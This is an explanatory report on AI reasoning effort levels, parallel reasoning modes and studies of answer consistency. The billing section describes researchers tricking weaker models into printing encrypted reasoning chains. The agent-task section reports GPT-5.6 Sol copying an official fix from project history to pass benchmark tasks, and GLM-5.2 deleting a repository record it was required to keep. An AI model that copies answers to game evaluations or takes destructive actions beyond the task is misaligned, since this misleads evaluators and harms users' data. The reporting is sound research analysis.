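Default effort levels differ between companies, so a test that leaves every model at its default compares different levels. According to UK AISI, a request with no effort setting runs at high on Claude Fable 5.1, at medium on GPT-6 Astra and at max on Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Even an explicit setting may not take effect. UK AISI notes that DeepSeek currently runs low-effort requests to its V4 Pro model at high effort but has indicated that it will change this. The same request would then produce a different amount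 of reasoning.

### What customers pay for and what they can see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all bill for the full chain of reasoning at the output rate, even when the customer can't read it. In one of Anthropic's examples, 312 of a response's 348 output tokens are reasoning. Claude's customers can choose to see a summary of the reasoning or none of it, for the same price. Google's API includes summaries only if the developer asks for them, and developers using OpenAI's API can also request them.

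Reasoning can cost more than the visible answers. Willison reproduced figures from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, for running its benchmarks on Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting. The run cost $2,407, including $815 for reasoning and $313 for visible output. Most of the rest went on input. The price per token is a poor guide to a task's cost because the customer doesn't know in advance how many tokens the model will use.

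The summaries may read very differently from the chains. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, the research on carried-over reasoning that Willison described, researchers also exposed the hidden text by passing encrypted chains from strong models to weaker models from the same company and tricking the weaker models into copying them out in plain text. A chain from GPT-5.5 about web design consisted of clipped notes such as "Need think architecture" and "Avoid maybe not". A sample summary in Google's documentation, by contrast, is chatty prose in full sentences. After the researchers reported the flaw to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, they could no longer carry out the attack.

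The companies also reveal little about how the settings work. Their guides describe each level in words such as "moderate" or "deep" but give no token ranges. Anthropic says that in adaptive thinking, Claude evaluates the complexity of the input and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. It gives no error rate for that evaluation, so customers can't tell how often the model skips reasoning it needed. The guides don't explain how the companies trained the models to respond to effort levels. The model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained could not follow a token target, so commercial models presumably learned to treat the levels as looser instructions.

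All three companies tell customers exactly how many reasoning tokens each response used, even when they withhold the reasoning text. Researchers can therefore check how much a higher setting lengthened the reasoning before attributing any change in the answers to the extra length.

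## How do Deep Think and pro modes differ from one longer chain?

A bill for 20,000 reasoning tokens doesn't show whether the model produced one chain of that length or five separate chains of 4,000. In the single chain, each step can draw on all the earlier ones, so the model can correct a mistake or build on a partial result, but it can also carry an early mistake through to the end. The five separate chains each start from the question, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, but none can use what another has found. They are also faster, because they can run at the same time and the customer waits only for the slowest.

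The system then has to turn the five answers into one. Software can choose the most common answer or one that passes a check, or the model can read all five attempts and write a new answer. Each method makes the final answer more stable in a different way, but any of them can produce a wrong answer.

### What Google and OpenAI disclose

Google's Deep Think uses both approaches. It generates ideas in parallel and combines them, and it also gets more thinking time. Google says it developed new reinforcement learning techniques that encourage the model to use longer reasoning paths. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) adds that the company trained the model on extra theorem-proving and problem-solving data, and gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. Deep Think therefore differed from the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro in its training as well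 as in how it ran.

OpenAI says less about pro mode, which it offers on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. According to OpenAI, the mode does "more model work" than standard mode, takes longer and uses more tokens, which are billed at the model's usual rates. Developers can combine pro mode with low effort, or standard mode with max effort. OpenAI's description could fit either several parallel chains or one chain with extra rounds of checking.

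Neither company publishes the full procedure, including how many chains run, whether each chain has access to the others, and what rule determines the final answer. Response times might offer outsiders a clue, since running chains in parallel adds little time even though it costs much more.

Google's usage limits suggest that Deep Think is expensive to run. In spring 2026, Google let subscribers to its top plan send up to 500 prompts a day to Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 10 to Deep Think. In May, Google replaced these quotas with limits based on computation, and Deep Think uses up those limits faster. A Deep Think response can take a few minutes, and Google notifies users when it is ready. In October, Li (2026) reported in *Gemini app limiting what models free & AI Plus users can access* that Google was adding Deep Think to AI Pro, a cheaper plan.

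### How much Deep Think adds

The table compares three versions of Deep Think with the models they were based on. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of hard academic questions from many fields, LiveCodeBench tests competitive programming, and ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles.

| Version | Test | Base model | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, August 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | 21.6% | 34.8% |
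| Gemini 2.5, August 2025 | AIME 2025 | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5, August 2025 | LiveCodeBench | 74.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3, December 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | 37.5% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1, February 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam | 44.4% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.1, February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 77.1% | 84.6% |

The February gains are much smaller than Google's presentation suggests. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced that version as a major upgrade and opened it to selected researchers and businesses through the API. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* says the mode runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but reports a gain of 53.5 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 over the older Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the fairer baseline, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists a score of 77.1% in what appears to be that model's column. If so, the newer base model accounts for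 46 of those points and Deep Think for 7.5.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from Deep Think fell from 13 points with Gemini 2.5 to about four with the later versions. The later base models may already have learned some of what Deep Think's training added. The scores also come from different testers. For the February comparison, Google DeepMind (2026) calculated Deep Think's score itself but took Gemini 3 Pro's from an outside leaderboard. Google does not appear to have published scores for a Deep Think mode based on Gemini 4.

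Results from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) suggest that Deep Think did more than make extra attempts. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 60.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. Google DeepMind gave Deep Think one attempt per problem. Pro's score seems to be among those it took from MathArena, an independent testing site, which were "best of 32". If so, choosing among 32 attempts by Pro earned only about half as many points as a single attempt by Deep Think. A research version of Deep Think had reached the gold-medal standard, but it took hours per problem. The faster version that Google released reached bronze.

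None of these comparisons includes token use or how often repeated runs agreed. They show that Deep Think is more accurate than its base model, but they don't show that it is more consistent or that it beats a single chain of the same total length.

### What a majority vote does

The simplest way to combine chains is a majority vote, also called self-consistency, which dates from 2022. Software counts the final answers, without using the reasoning, and returns the most common one.

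Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model is right in 60% of independent runs. A vote among five runs is right when at least three of them are right. There are ten ways to pick which three runs are right, five ways to pick four, and one way for all five to be right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If the model is right in only 40% of runs, voting lowers accuracy to 32%. The last two columns of the next table show how often a user who asks twice gets the same answer, first from single runs and then from five-run votes.

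| Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a five-run vote | Two single runs agree | Two votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 68% | 89% |
| 40% | 32% | 52% | 57% |
| 60% | 68% | 52% | 57% |
| 80% | 94% | 68% | 89% |

Voting makes the answer more repeatable whether or not it is right, and agreement rises by the same amount at 40% accuracy as at 60%. The effect grows with the number of runs. A vote over 101 runs raises 60% accuracy to about 98% and lowers 40% accuracy to about 2%. In the second case, a user who repeated the whole vote would almost always get the same wrong answer, and might mistake that agreement for evidence that the answer was right.

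With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 40% of runs give the right answer and the rest divide equally among three wrong ones, a vote over enough runs will almost always pick the right answer. The vote fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

### When runs make the same mistake

The voting arithmetic assumes independent runs, but a model that tends to misread a question will misread it the same way in most runs. A benchmark average can hide this problem because it doesn't show how errors are spread across questions, and the effect of voting depends on that spread.

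Suppose three models each average 60% on a test with two possible answers per question. The first is right in 60% of runs on every question, so taking the majority answer from five runs raises its score to 68%. The second is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the others, so voting doesn't change its score. The third is right in 90% of runs on half the questions and in 30% on the other half. Voting raises its score to 99% on the first half but lowers it to 16% on the second, so its average falls to 58%.

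Repeated errors of this kind may explain why voting barely helped o1 on GPQA. Hägele and colleagues found in an experiment that combining runs reduced the variance in a model's errors.

Varying the prompt can make the chains' mistakes less alike. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes "balanced prompting", in which researchers ask for a proof and a refutation of the same claim at once. This guards against every chain assuming the claim is true. Letting chains share ideas, as Deep Think apparently does, could make their mistakes more alike if a persuasive mistake in one spreads to the rest.

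### Checking answers or writing a new one

A verifier can pick out a right answer that would lose a vote. Suppose again that each run is right 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of five runs is right is 92%, so a perfect verifier would raise accuracy from 40% to 92%, while a vote would lower it to 32%. The verifier might be a set of tests for a program, or proof-checking software or another model for a mathematical proof.

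Imperfect verifiers work well only if right answers are reasonably common. If a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and 40% of runs are right, then 86% of the answers that pass are right. On a harder question, where only 2% of runs are right, that share falls to about 16%. Adding runs makes it more likely that some answer passes, without making that answer more likely to be right.

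Google built a system of this kind, a mathematics agent called Aletheia, on top of Deep Think. As Luong and Mirrokni describe it, one component writes a solution and a second checks it for flaws. If the solution needs small fixes, a third component revises it and sends it back for another check. If the flaws are serious, the agent starts again. Unlike a vote, which always returns an answer, Aletheia can also report that it failed to solve the problem.

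Luong and Mirrokni compared Aletheia with Deep Think alone on two sets of mathematics problems, graded by human experts. On olympiad-level proofs, Deep Think's score rose steadily with test-time compute to about 90%, and Aletheia scored slightly higher with less compute. On PhD-level exercises, Deep Think reached 30% early, then fluctuated and ended near 38%, while Aletheia scored about 46%. How a system uses its compute can therefore matter more than how much it uses, although Aletheia can also search the web, which may explain some of its lead.

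In synthesis, the model reads several attempts and writes a new answer. Google says that Deep Think revises and combines ideas, which suggests that it works at least partly this way. Synthesis suits essays, designs and long programs, where no two attempts match exactly and so a vote can't pick a winner. It can join the sound first half of one proof to the sound second half of another, producing an answer that none of the chains reached. But writing the new answer can also introduce errors. If four chains out of five are right, a vote returns their answer, while a synthesis might adopt the fifth chain's error.

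### Prefix consistency

A newer method tests each chain before counting its vote. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut a finished chain at 75% of its length, have the model rewrite the rest, and check whether it reaches the same answer. If it does, that answer gets a full vote. If the answer changes, the old and new answers each get a half, a quarter or an eighth of a vote, depending on the version of the method.

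This works because right answers survive the restart more often than wrong ones. The researchers tested five open models, including two from OpenAI, on four sets of mathematics and science questions, and found this difference in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The gap varied widely, as these examples show.

| Model and test | Right answers that recur | Wrong answers that recur |
|---|---|---|
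| GPT-OSS-120B, science olympiad questions | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Nemotron2-9B, science olympiad questions | 45.0% | 37.5% |

At the first row's rates, this can overturn a majority on a question with two possible answers. Of 100 chains, 40 are right and 60 are wrong, so an ordinary vote picks the wrong answer. After the restart, about 26 of the right chains repeat their answer, but only about 13 of the wrong ones do. Each of the remaining chains gives one answer before the restart and the other after it, so its two smaller votes cancel out. The right answer wins by about 26 votes to 13.

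In general, Iwase and colleagues prove that with two possible answers and enough chains, the right one wins if the accuracy of a single run exceeds

wrong-answer recurrence ÷ (right-answer recurrence + wrong-answer recurrence)

An ordinary vote needs more than 50%. The first row's rates lower the threshold to 25%, but the AIME rates lower it only to 39%, because the model's wrong answers on AIME usually recur too. A mistake the model makes early and never reconsiders will often survive the restart, because it is in the part of the chain that stays.

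The researchers also compared prefix consistency with methods that weight votes by the model's confidence. They scored each method on how well it ranked right chains above wrong ones on the same question, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Prefix consistency did best in 15 of the 20 combinations and usually scored around 0.7, so it is useful but far from reliable. It typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting to reach the accuracy at which voting levels off, and in the best case 21 times fewer.

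Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't readily apply the method, because they can't see a full chain or restart it partway through. The companies could use it internally.

### One long chain or several short ones at the same cost

Five chains use about five times as much compute as one of the same length, so the fair comparison is with a single chain five times as long. Ghosal and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches at equal compute and found that parallel chains did better, but they lengthened the single chain by forcing the model to continue after it had tried to stop. A single chain might do better if the model planned for the extra length from the start.

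The result should also depend on the question. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time with 4,000 tokens, and its accuracy rises by the same amount each time the length doubles, roughly as Anthropic found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Going from 4,000 to 20,000 tokens is about 2.3 doublings. If there are two possible answers, a vote over five short chains would be right 68% of the time, so one long chain does better if each doubling adds more than about 3.6 percentage points. If the model starts at 40%, the vote's accuracy drops to 32%, and the long chain does better even if the extra length adds nothing.

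Parallel chains are therefore most useful when the model usually gets a question right but sometimes makes a mistake, or when a good verifier is available. A longer chain works better when the model needs more steps to reach the answer, because running five chains doesn't help if each one is too short.

Developers can run a version of this comparison on OpenAI's models by giving the same questions to pro mode at a lower effort level and standard mode at a higher one, adjusting the levels until both use about the same number of tokens. Running each question several times would show which mode is more accurate and which is more consistent, even though OpenAI doesn't disclose how pro mode works.

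## Does a higher effort setting make answers more consistent?

A higher effort setting usually makes answers more consistent on short text questions with one right answer. The evidence is weaker for questions about images and for long tasks that involve tools, and the setting made almost no difference in a test of product recommendations. Researchers changed only the effort setting in all of these experiments. But several experiments measured only how often a model succeeded, and a model can keep the same success rate while succeeding on different questions each time.

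### Sixteen right answers in a row

Kelly and colleagues ran 21 models on their elementary questions at low effort and at a higher setting, with six runs per question at each setting. Even at low effort, most models could produce at least one right answer in almost every family of four questions. Higher effort mainly raised the strict score, which is the chance that all sixteen runs in a family are right. That score rose from 63.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and from 35.3% to 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

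A strict score can rise simply because a model makes fewer mistakes. Carbon's accuracy on single runs rose only from 90.9% to 95.6%, but requiring sixteen right answers magnifies that gain. Comparing pass@4 with pass^4 on individual questions measures consistency better. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong affect both scores equally, so the gap between the scores comes from questions on which the model's runs disagree.

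The table gives low effort first and then the highest setting tested.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer | pass@4 | pass^4 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 97.9% → 97.9% | 90.7% → 97.5% | 7.2 → 0.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 95.6% → 97.0% | 84.4% → 93.8% | 11.2 → 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 86.4% → 94.5% | 71.4% → 89.2% | 15.0 → 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 93.7% → 95.3% | 87.7% → 91.5% | 6.0 → 3.8 |
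| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 97.6% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 95.6% | 1.6 → 2.3 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. Higher effort did not change its pass@4, the share of questions it answers correctly at least once in four runs. It improved by more reliably answering questions it had been getting right only some of the time, and nearly all of its remaining mistakes repeat in every run. This fits the finding by Hägele and colleagues that a larger thinking budget made errors less incoherent.

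The gap narrowed for 18 of the 21 models. For the other three (Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro), it widened by about a point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Some narrowing is bound to happen as accuracy approaches 100%, because the runs have less room to disagree, but customers still get steadier answers.

Five models barely reasoned at low effort, averaging fewer than 35 reasoning tokens per answer, and their strict scores all rose by at least 17 points at the higher setting. Neon and Hydrogen already used several hundred tokens at low effort. Their strict scores did not improve at the higher setting, although Neon used 12 times as many tokens and Hydrogen 23 times as many. Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception, because it used 752 tokens at low effort and its strict score still rose from 10.9% to 41.6%.

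Gemini 3.6 Flash, which the researchers tested at three settings, shows the same diminishing returns within one model. Its strict score was 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort with about 1,000 tokens, and 44.7% at high effort with about 3,500. Much of the evidence that effort improves consistency therefore shows that some reasoning beats almost none, and is less informative about moving from medium to max.

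The team's selection of questions probably enlarges the gains. A question qualified only if at least one of five older models failed it at least once in four runs, and the variants had to pass a similar test. This favours questions that models get right some of the time, where extra reasoning can help most. Everyday requests probably benefit less. However, 16 of the 18 current models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so their failures did not determine which questions it collected.

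### Reasoning about pictures

Higher effort affects text and image questions very differently, which averages over the whole test don't show. When Carbon went from low to high effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

The narrower categories follow the same pattern. Across the 18 current models, higher effort raised the average strict score by 28.5 points on questions with strict constraints, such as formatting rules, and by 26 points on reordering or editing strings of text, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects in a picture. Kelly and colleagues think that reasoning helps on text because it allows models to correct procedural mistakes. A model that spells out a word letter by letter can correct the list if it skips one. If it has miscounted the mugs in a photograph, longer reasoning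 may only build on the wrong count.

Ten of the 21 models had a lower strict score on vision questions at the higher setting than at the low one, although seven of them lost less than five points. Hydrogen had the largest drop, from 62.1% to 47.9%, while its score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 85.5% to 93.3%. Its overall result was flat because gains offset losses. The vision category has only 51 families, so chance could account for a good part of the drop in its vision score.

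In *CaveBench*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University found a similar split on a harder visual task. Models looked at seven images from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin containing pendulums and balloons, and had to work out which hidden controls someone had operated at each of six steps. An answer counted as correct only if all six steps were right. From low to high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on 200 questions rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, or from 31 correct answers to 16.

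This fall is less surprising given Gemini 3.8 Flash's results on the elementary questions, where higher effort raised its overall strict score by 17 points but slightly lowered its vision score. Lin and colleagues suggest that extra effort can lead a model to attend to more details of an image without interpreting them correctly, and that these misreadings then affect later steps. They did not test this explanation.

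The same model scored 21.5% on these 200 questions in the paper's main comparison, a separate evaluation. That is higher than its score at either effort setting, so some of the fall may be ordinary variation between runs. The results for individual apparatuses are even less reliable because each figure is based on ten questions. GPT-6.1 Sol went from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and from 70% to 50% on a device that shows stress in transparent material. The effort experiment measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether either model became more consistent.

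### The same facts in different words

Users who ask a question twice rarely use the same words. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tests whether a higher effort setting helps GPT-5.4 give the same answer to two equivalent descriptions. The first description listed facts about a line of people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in shuffled order, followed by a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. The second reworded some of the facts without changing the right answer, for example to "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffled them all again.

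The upper half of the table combines lines of 4 to 1,024 people, and the lower half covers lines of 2,048.

| People in line | Effort | Right, original | Right, reworded | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1,024 | none | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| 4 to 1,024 | low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 4 to 1,024 | medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| 4 to 1,024 | high | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
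| 2,048 | none | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| 2,048 | low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| 2,048 | medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| 2,048 | high | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

Up to 1,024 people, higher effort improved both accuracy and consistency, with most of the gain coming from the step from none to low. At 2,048 people, high effort got the original wording right 94% of the time and the reworded version 65% of the time. None of these answers hit the token limit. Jiang and Zhai caution that they also changed how they presented the facts in the 2,048-person test, so length alone may not explain the inconsistency.

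At 2,048, agreement alone would misleadingly rank low effort as the most reliable setting. The model gave the same answer to both wordings 82.5% of the time, far more often than at high effort, but it did little better than guessing on the reworded version. The paper's correction for chance implies that the model gave the same one of the two possible answers to roughly 90% of the questions, so its answers to the two wordings would usually match anyway.

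### When there is no right answer

Accuracy and consistency can't be confused in this way when a question has many acceptable answers. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) examined two models that searched the web and recommended products in response to prompts such as "best CRM" (customer relationship management software). The team ran 50 prompts 30 times each, within one day, at low and at high effort.

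They compared each pair of brand recommendation lists by dividing the number of brands the lists share by the number of distinct brands across both. If one list contains A, B and C and the other contains B, C and D, the lists share two of the four brands and score 0.5. Identical lists score 1.

| What two runs of one prompt share | GPT-5.4 mini, low → high | Claude Sonnet 4.6, low → high |
|---|---|---|
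| Recommended brands | 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Websites consulted | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.63 → 0.74 |

Raising the effort setting barely changed how well each model's recommendations matched from run to run, even though it made both models consult more similar sets of websites. Low-effort and high-effort lists for the same prompt differed about as much as two lists produced at the same setting.

Rewording had a much larger effect. Lists for two prompts with only minor differences in wording, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM", scored only 0.288 on average. The paper reports that high effort changed this score by no more than 0.05 in either direction, but the team tested high effort on reworded prompts only with GPT-5.4 mini. All the authors work at the company Unusual, and the paper criticises other companies' tools for tracking brands in AI answers, so they may have a commercial interest in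 the result.

Jack and colleagues argue that extra reasoning makes mathematical answers more consistent because correct chains of reasoning converge on one result. A request for the best CRM has no single result for them to converge on. The same may be true of other open-ended requests, such as those for advice or a draft, but this experiment covers only shopping requests.

### Tasks that higher effort appears to lose

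*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares effort settings on cost and success, with little on consistency. The researchers tested eight models, made up of three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and four open-weight models. Most of them work at Together AI, which hosts open-weight models. They ran two sets of short questions, AIME 2026 and GPQA, several times each. They also used two sets of agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. These were the 89 command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench and 44 of the repairs to real software projects in SWE-Bench Pro. They ran each agent task once per effort level.

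Higher effort usually helped on the short questions. On AIME, seven of the eight models were more accurate at their top setting than at their lowest reasoning level. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 97.3%. Each figure is an average over ten runs per problem.

Sun and colleagues found that all eight models on Terminal-Bench failed some tasks at a higher effort level that they had solved at a lower one. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Even when a model's total rises, it may still fail some questions it had previously solved. The open-weight model Inkling gained a net 16 questions on GPQA between low and medium, but at medium it failed all four attempts on five questions that it had solved at low.

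One run per setting can't establish that extra reasoning spoiled those answers. Suppose that 20 of the 89 tasks are ones the model solves half the time at either setting. A single run at each setting would then show about five tasks lost and five gained, even though the setting had no effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's results changed on 13 tasks, split eight to five. If each change was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time.

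The team therefore checked the finding on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with published results for five of the models, each run four times per task at each effort level. A task now counted as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four runs at the higher one. Every model still lost tasks between every pair of neighbouring levels. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh.

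Chance can also produce this pattern. If a model solves a task in a quarter of its runs at both effort levels, it has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four runs and a 32% chance of failing all four. About 22% of the time, it will therefore solve the task at the lower level but never at the higher one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance, and they decline to call them systematic decreases. Some other passages in the paper are less careful. In one, they cite the four-run results to say that more effort can still reduce the number of tasks solved. The number did fall in the recorded runs, but that doesn't show that effort was the cause. Telling an 80% success rate from a 90% one on a single task would take roughly 200 runs at each setting.

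The reversals do matter to someone who runs a task once. A task that succeeded at a lower effort setting can still fail at a higher one, because the result of each attempt depends partly on chance. The paper also cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an earlier project in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

The way developers create effort levels doesn't rule out real losses either. Sun and colleagues collected what the makers of open-weight models have disclosed about their methods. DeepSeek trained specialist versions of V4 with different length penalties, then combined them into one model. Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget on each problem. Thinking Machines Lab gave Inkling an effort number during training and penalised it for each token. These methods all train a model to adjust how much it writes, but none requires the higher setting to do better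 on every task.

### What an agent does with more effort

At higher effort, an agent reasons longer before each step and also takes more steps. The researchers compared costs on tasks that a model had solved at every effort level, where extra spending could not have produced more successes. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 per task at low to $1.24 at xhigh, and the number of calls to the model nearly doubled. Each call also processes everything that came before it, so long sessions become expensive even if the reasoning at each step is short. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

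Turning reasoning off sometimes raised costs. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as it did at low effort. It averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, apparently because it used trial and error instead of reasoning.

The models used some of the extra steps for checking. Sun and colleagues used a model to label the actions in a sample of sessions. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest annotated effort levels, the average number of checking actions rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks that it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. More checking often left the result unchanged, and sometimes the model checked the wrong thing. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 passed a task about removing secrets from a code repository at its lower effort setting. At max effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the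 repository's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep.

GPT-5.6 Sol spent other steps looking for an existing answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks come with each project's history, which can contain the official fix. The model read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. In one case, it passed without any reasoning, repairing the fault in 15 calls for $0.19. At xhigh it also passed, but after doing the same work it searched the history, found the official fix and copied it over its own, which brought the cost to $1.00.

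The team then removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 61.4% of tasks at low effort and 77.3% at xhigh in the original version, but it solved 59.1% at both settings in the corrected one. These figures are imprecise because there were only 44 tasks, but much of the model's apparent gain from effort seems to have come from finding existing answers. Kimi K3 still improved in the corrected version, from 54.5% at low to 70.5% at max.

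### Thinking against the clock

More steps take more time, which can cancel out the benefit of higher effort when there is a deadline. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 25 minutes to repair a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Another AI agent had planted two or three faults in the weights. The score was the share of lost performance that the repair recovered. For example, if the faults had cut an image classifier's accuracy from 71% to 12%, a repair that raised it to 49% scored 63%.

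The researchers varied the effort setting for seven models on nine of these problems, mostly with two attempts each. The table gives the average share of performance recovered.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26% | 32% | 35% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% | 23% | 29% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 12% | 20% | 24% |
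| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 17% | 17% | 26% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 33% | 37% | 31% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 32% | 20% | 22% | not offered |

Higher effort doesn't change consistency in the same direction for all seven. Many of the differences between effort levels are also no larger than the variation between attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 18% and 28% in two rounds at the same medium setting, a larger gap than between any two of its effort levels.

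Neon's result is better supported because the team repeated the comparison on all 42 of its problems. Neon recovered 37% at medium and 28% at xhigh, although it fully or nearly repaired slightly more networks at xhigh (24 in 84 attempts, compared with 22 at medium). Neon seems to have been limited by time. On the nine problems, it tested the network a median of 14 times at xhigh and 21 times at medium, both well below the limit of 50. When Faro and colleagues gave it two hours at xhigh, its average recovery rose from 25% to 83%.

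Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, stopped on its own after seven to ten minutes at low and medium effort and after 15 to 18 minutes at the two higher settings, so higher effort probably helped by keeping it working longer. An effort setting can therefore affect results by changing how long an agent keeps working or how much of its time limit it uses, as well as how well it reasons.

### The results by type of task

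| Type of task | Study | What it measured | Effect of higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text puzzles | Kelly and colleagues | consistency and accuracy | large gains in both for most models |
| Facts in two wordings | Jiang and Zhai | consistency and accuracy | near-perfect up to 1,024 people, poor agreement at 2,048 |
| Competition mathematics and science | Sun and colleagues | accuracy | usually higher |
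| Simple questions about images | Kelly and colleagues | consistency and accuracy | small gains on average, losses for some models |
| Physical causes from images | Lin and colleagues | accuracy | one model gained, one lost |
| Product recommendations | Jack and colleagues | consistency | almost none |
| Command-line and software tasks | Sun and colleagues | accuracy, mostly from single runs | often higher, with reversals |
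| Repairs under a time limit | Faro and colleagues | share of performance recovered | no common direction |

The studies of long tasks with tools all measured success, but none ran each task often enough at each setting to show how consistent an agent's results were. The gains in consistency were found on short questions that a model answers in one go, and they may not carry over to an agent that takes a hundred steps.

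### Starting low and trying again

If higher effort is expensive and only some tasks need it, customers would want to know in advance which ones. Sun and colleagues asked models to choose their own effort level after reading a task description, and the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. With adaptive thinking, Claude has a similar problem when a request arrives, although it can also adjust as it reasons.

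The researchers had more success with a simple policy in which the model tries each task at its lowest reasoning level, and software or a person checks the result. If the check fails, the model starts over at the highest level. Compared with always using the highest level tested, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%.

The paper reports that the policy matched or beat the top setting for every model on every benchmark. Its score could not have been lower than the top setting's, because the team calculated it from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either the low or the high attempt had passed. The policy also gets two attempts per task, while the fixed setting gets one. On DeepSWE, the researchers made the comparison fairer by allowing a second attempt in every case.

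| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Here "high" means xhigh, and the dollar figures are average costs per task. Two attempts at xhigh solved the most tasks. Starting at low effort reduced the share of tasks solved by three to eight percentage points and the cost by 29% to 38%.

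The policy saves more when the first attempt succeeds more often. The median saving compared with the top setting was 41.5% on GPQA and 25.3% on AIME. On Terminal-Bench, four of the eight models cost more under the policy, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost rose by 88%, because the customer pays for every failed first attempt.

All these figures also assume that the check never makes a mistake. Suppose a model is right on 70% of tasks at low effort and the check wrongly accepts a fifth of the bad answers. Then 6% of all tasks end with a wrong answer and no second attempt. Programmers can often check answers by running a set of tests, but a shop that answers refund emails would need a person or a second model to judge each reply before it could decide whether to try again.

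## Are a model's errors more random when it reasons longer?

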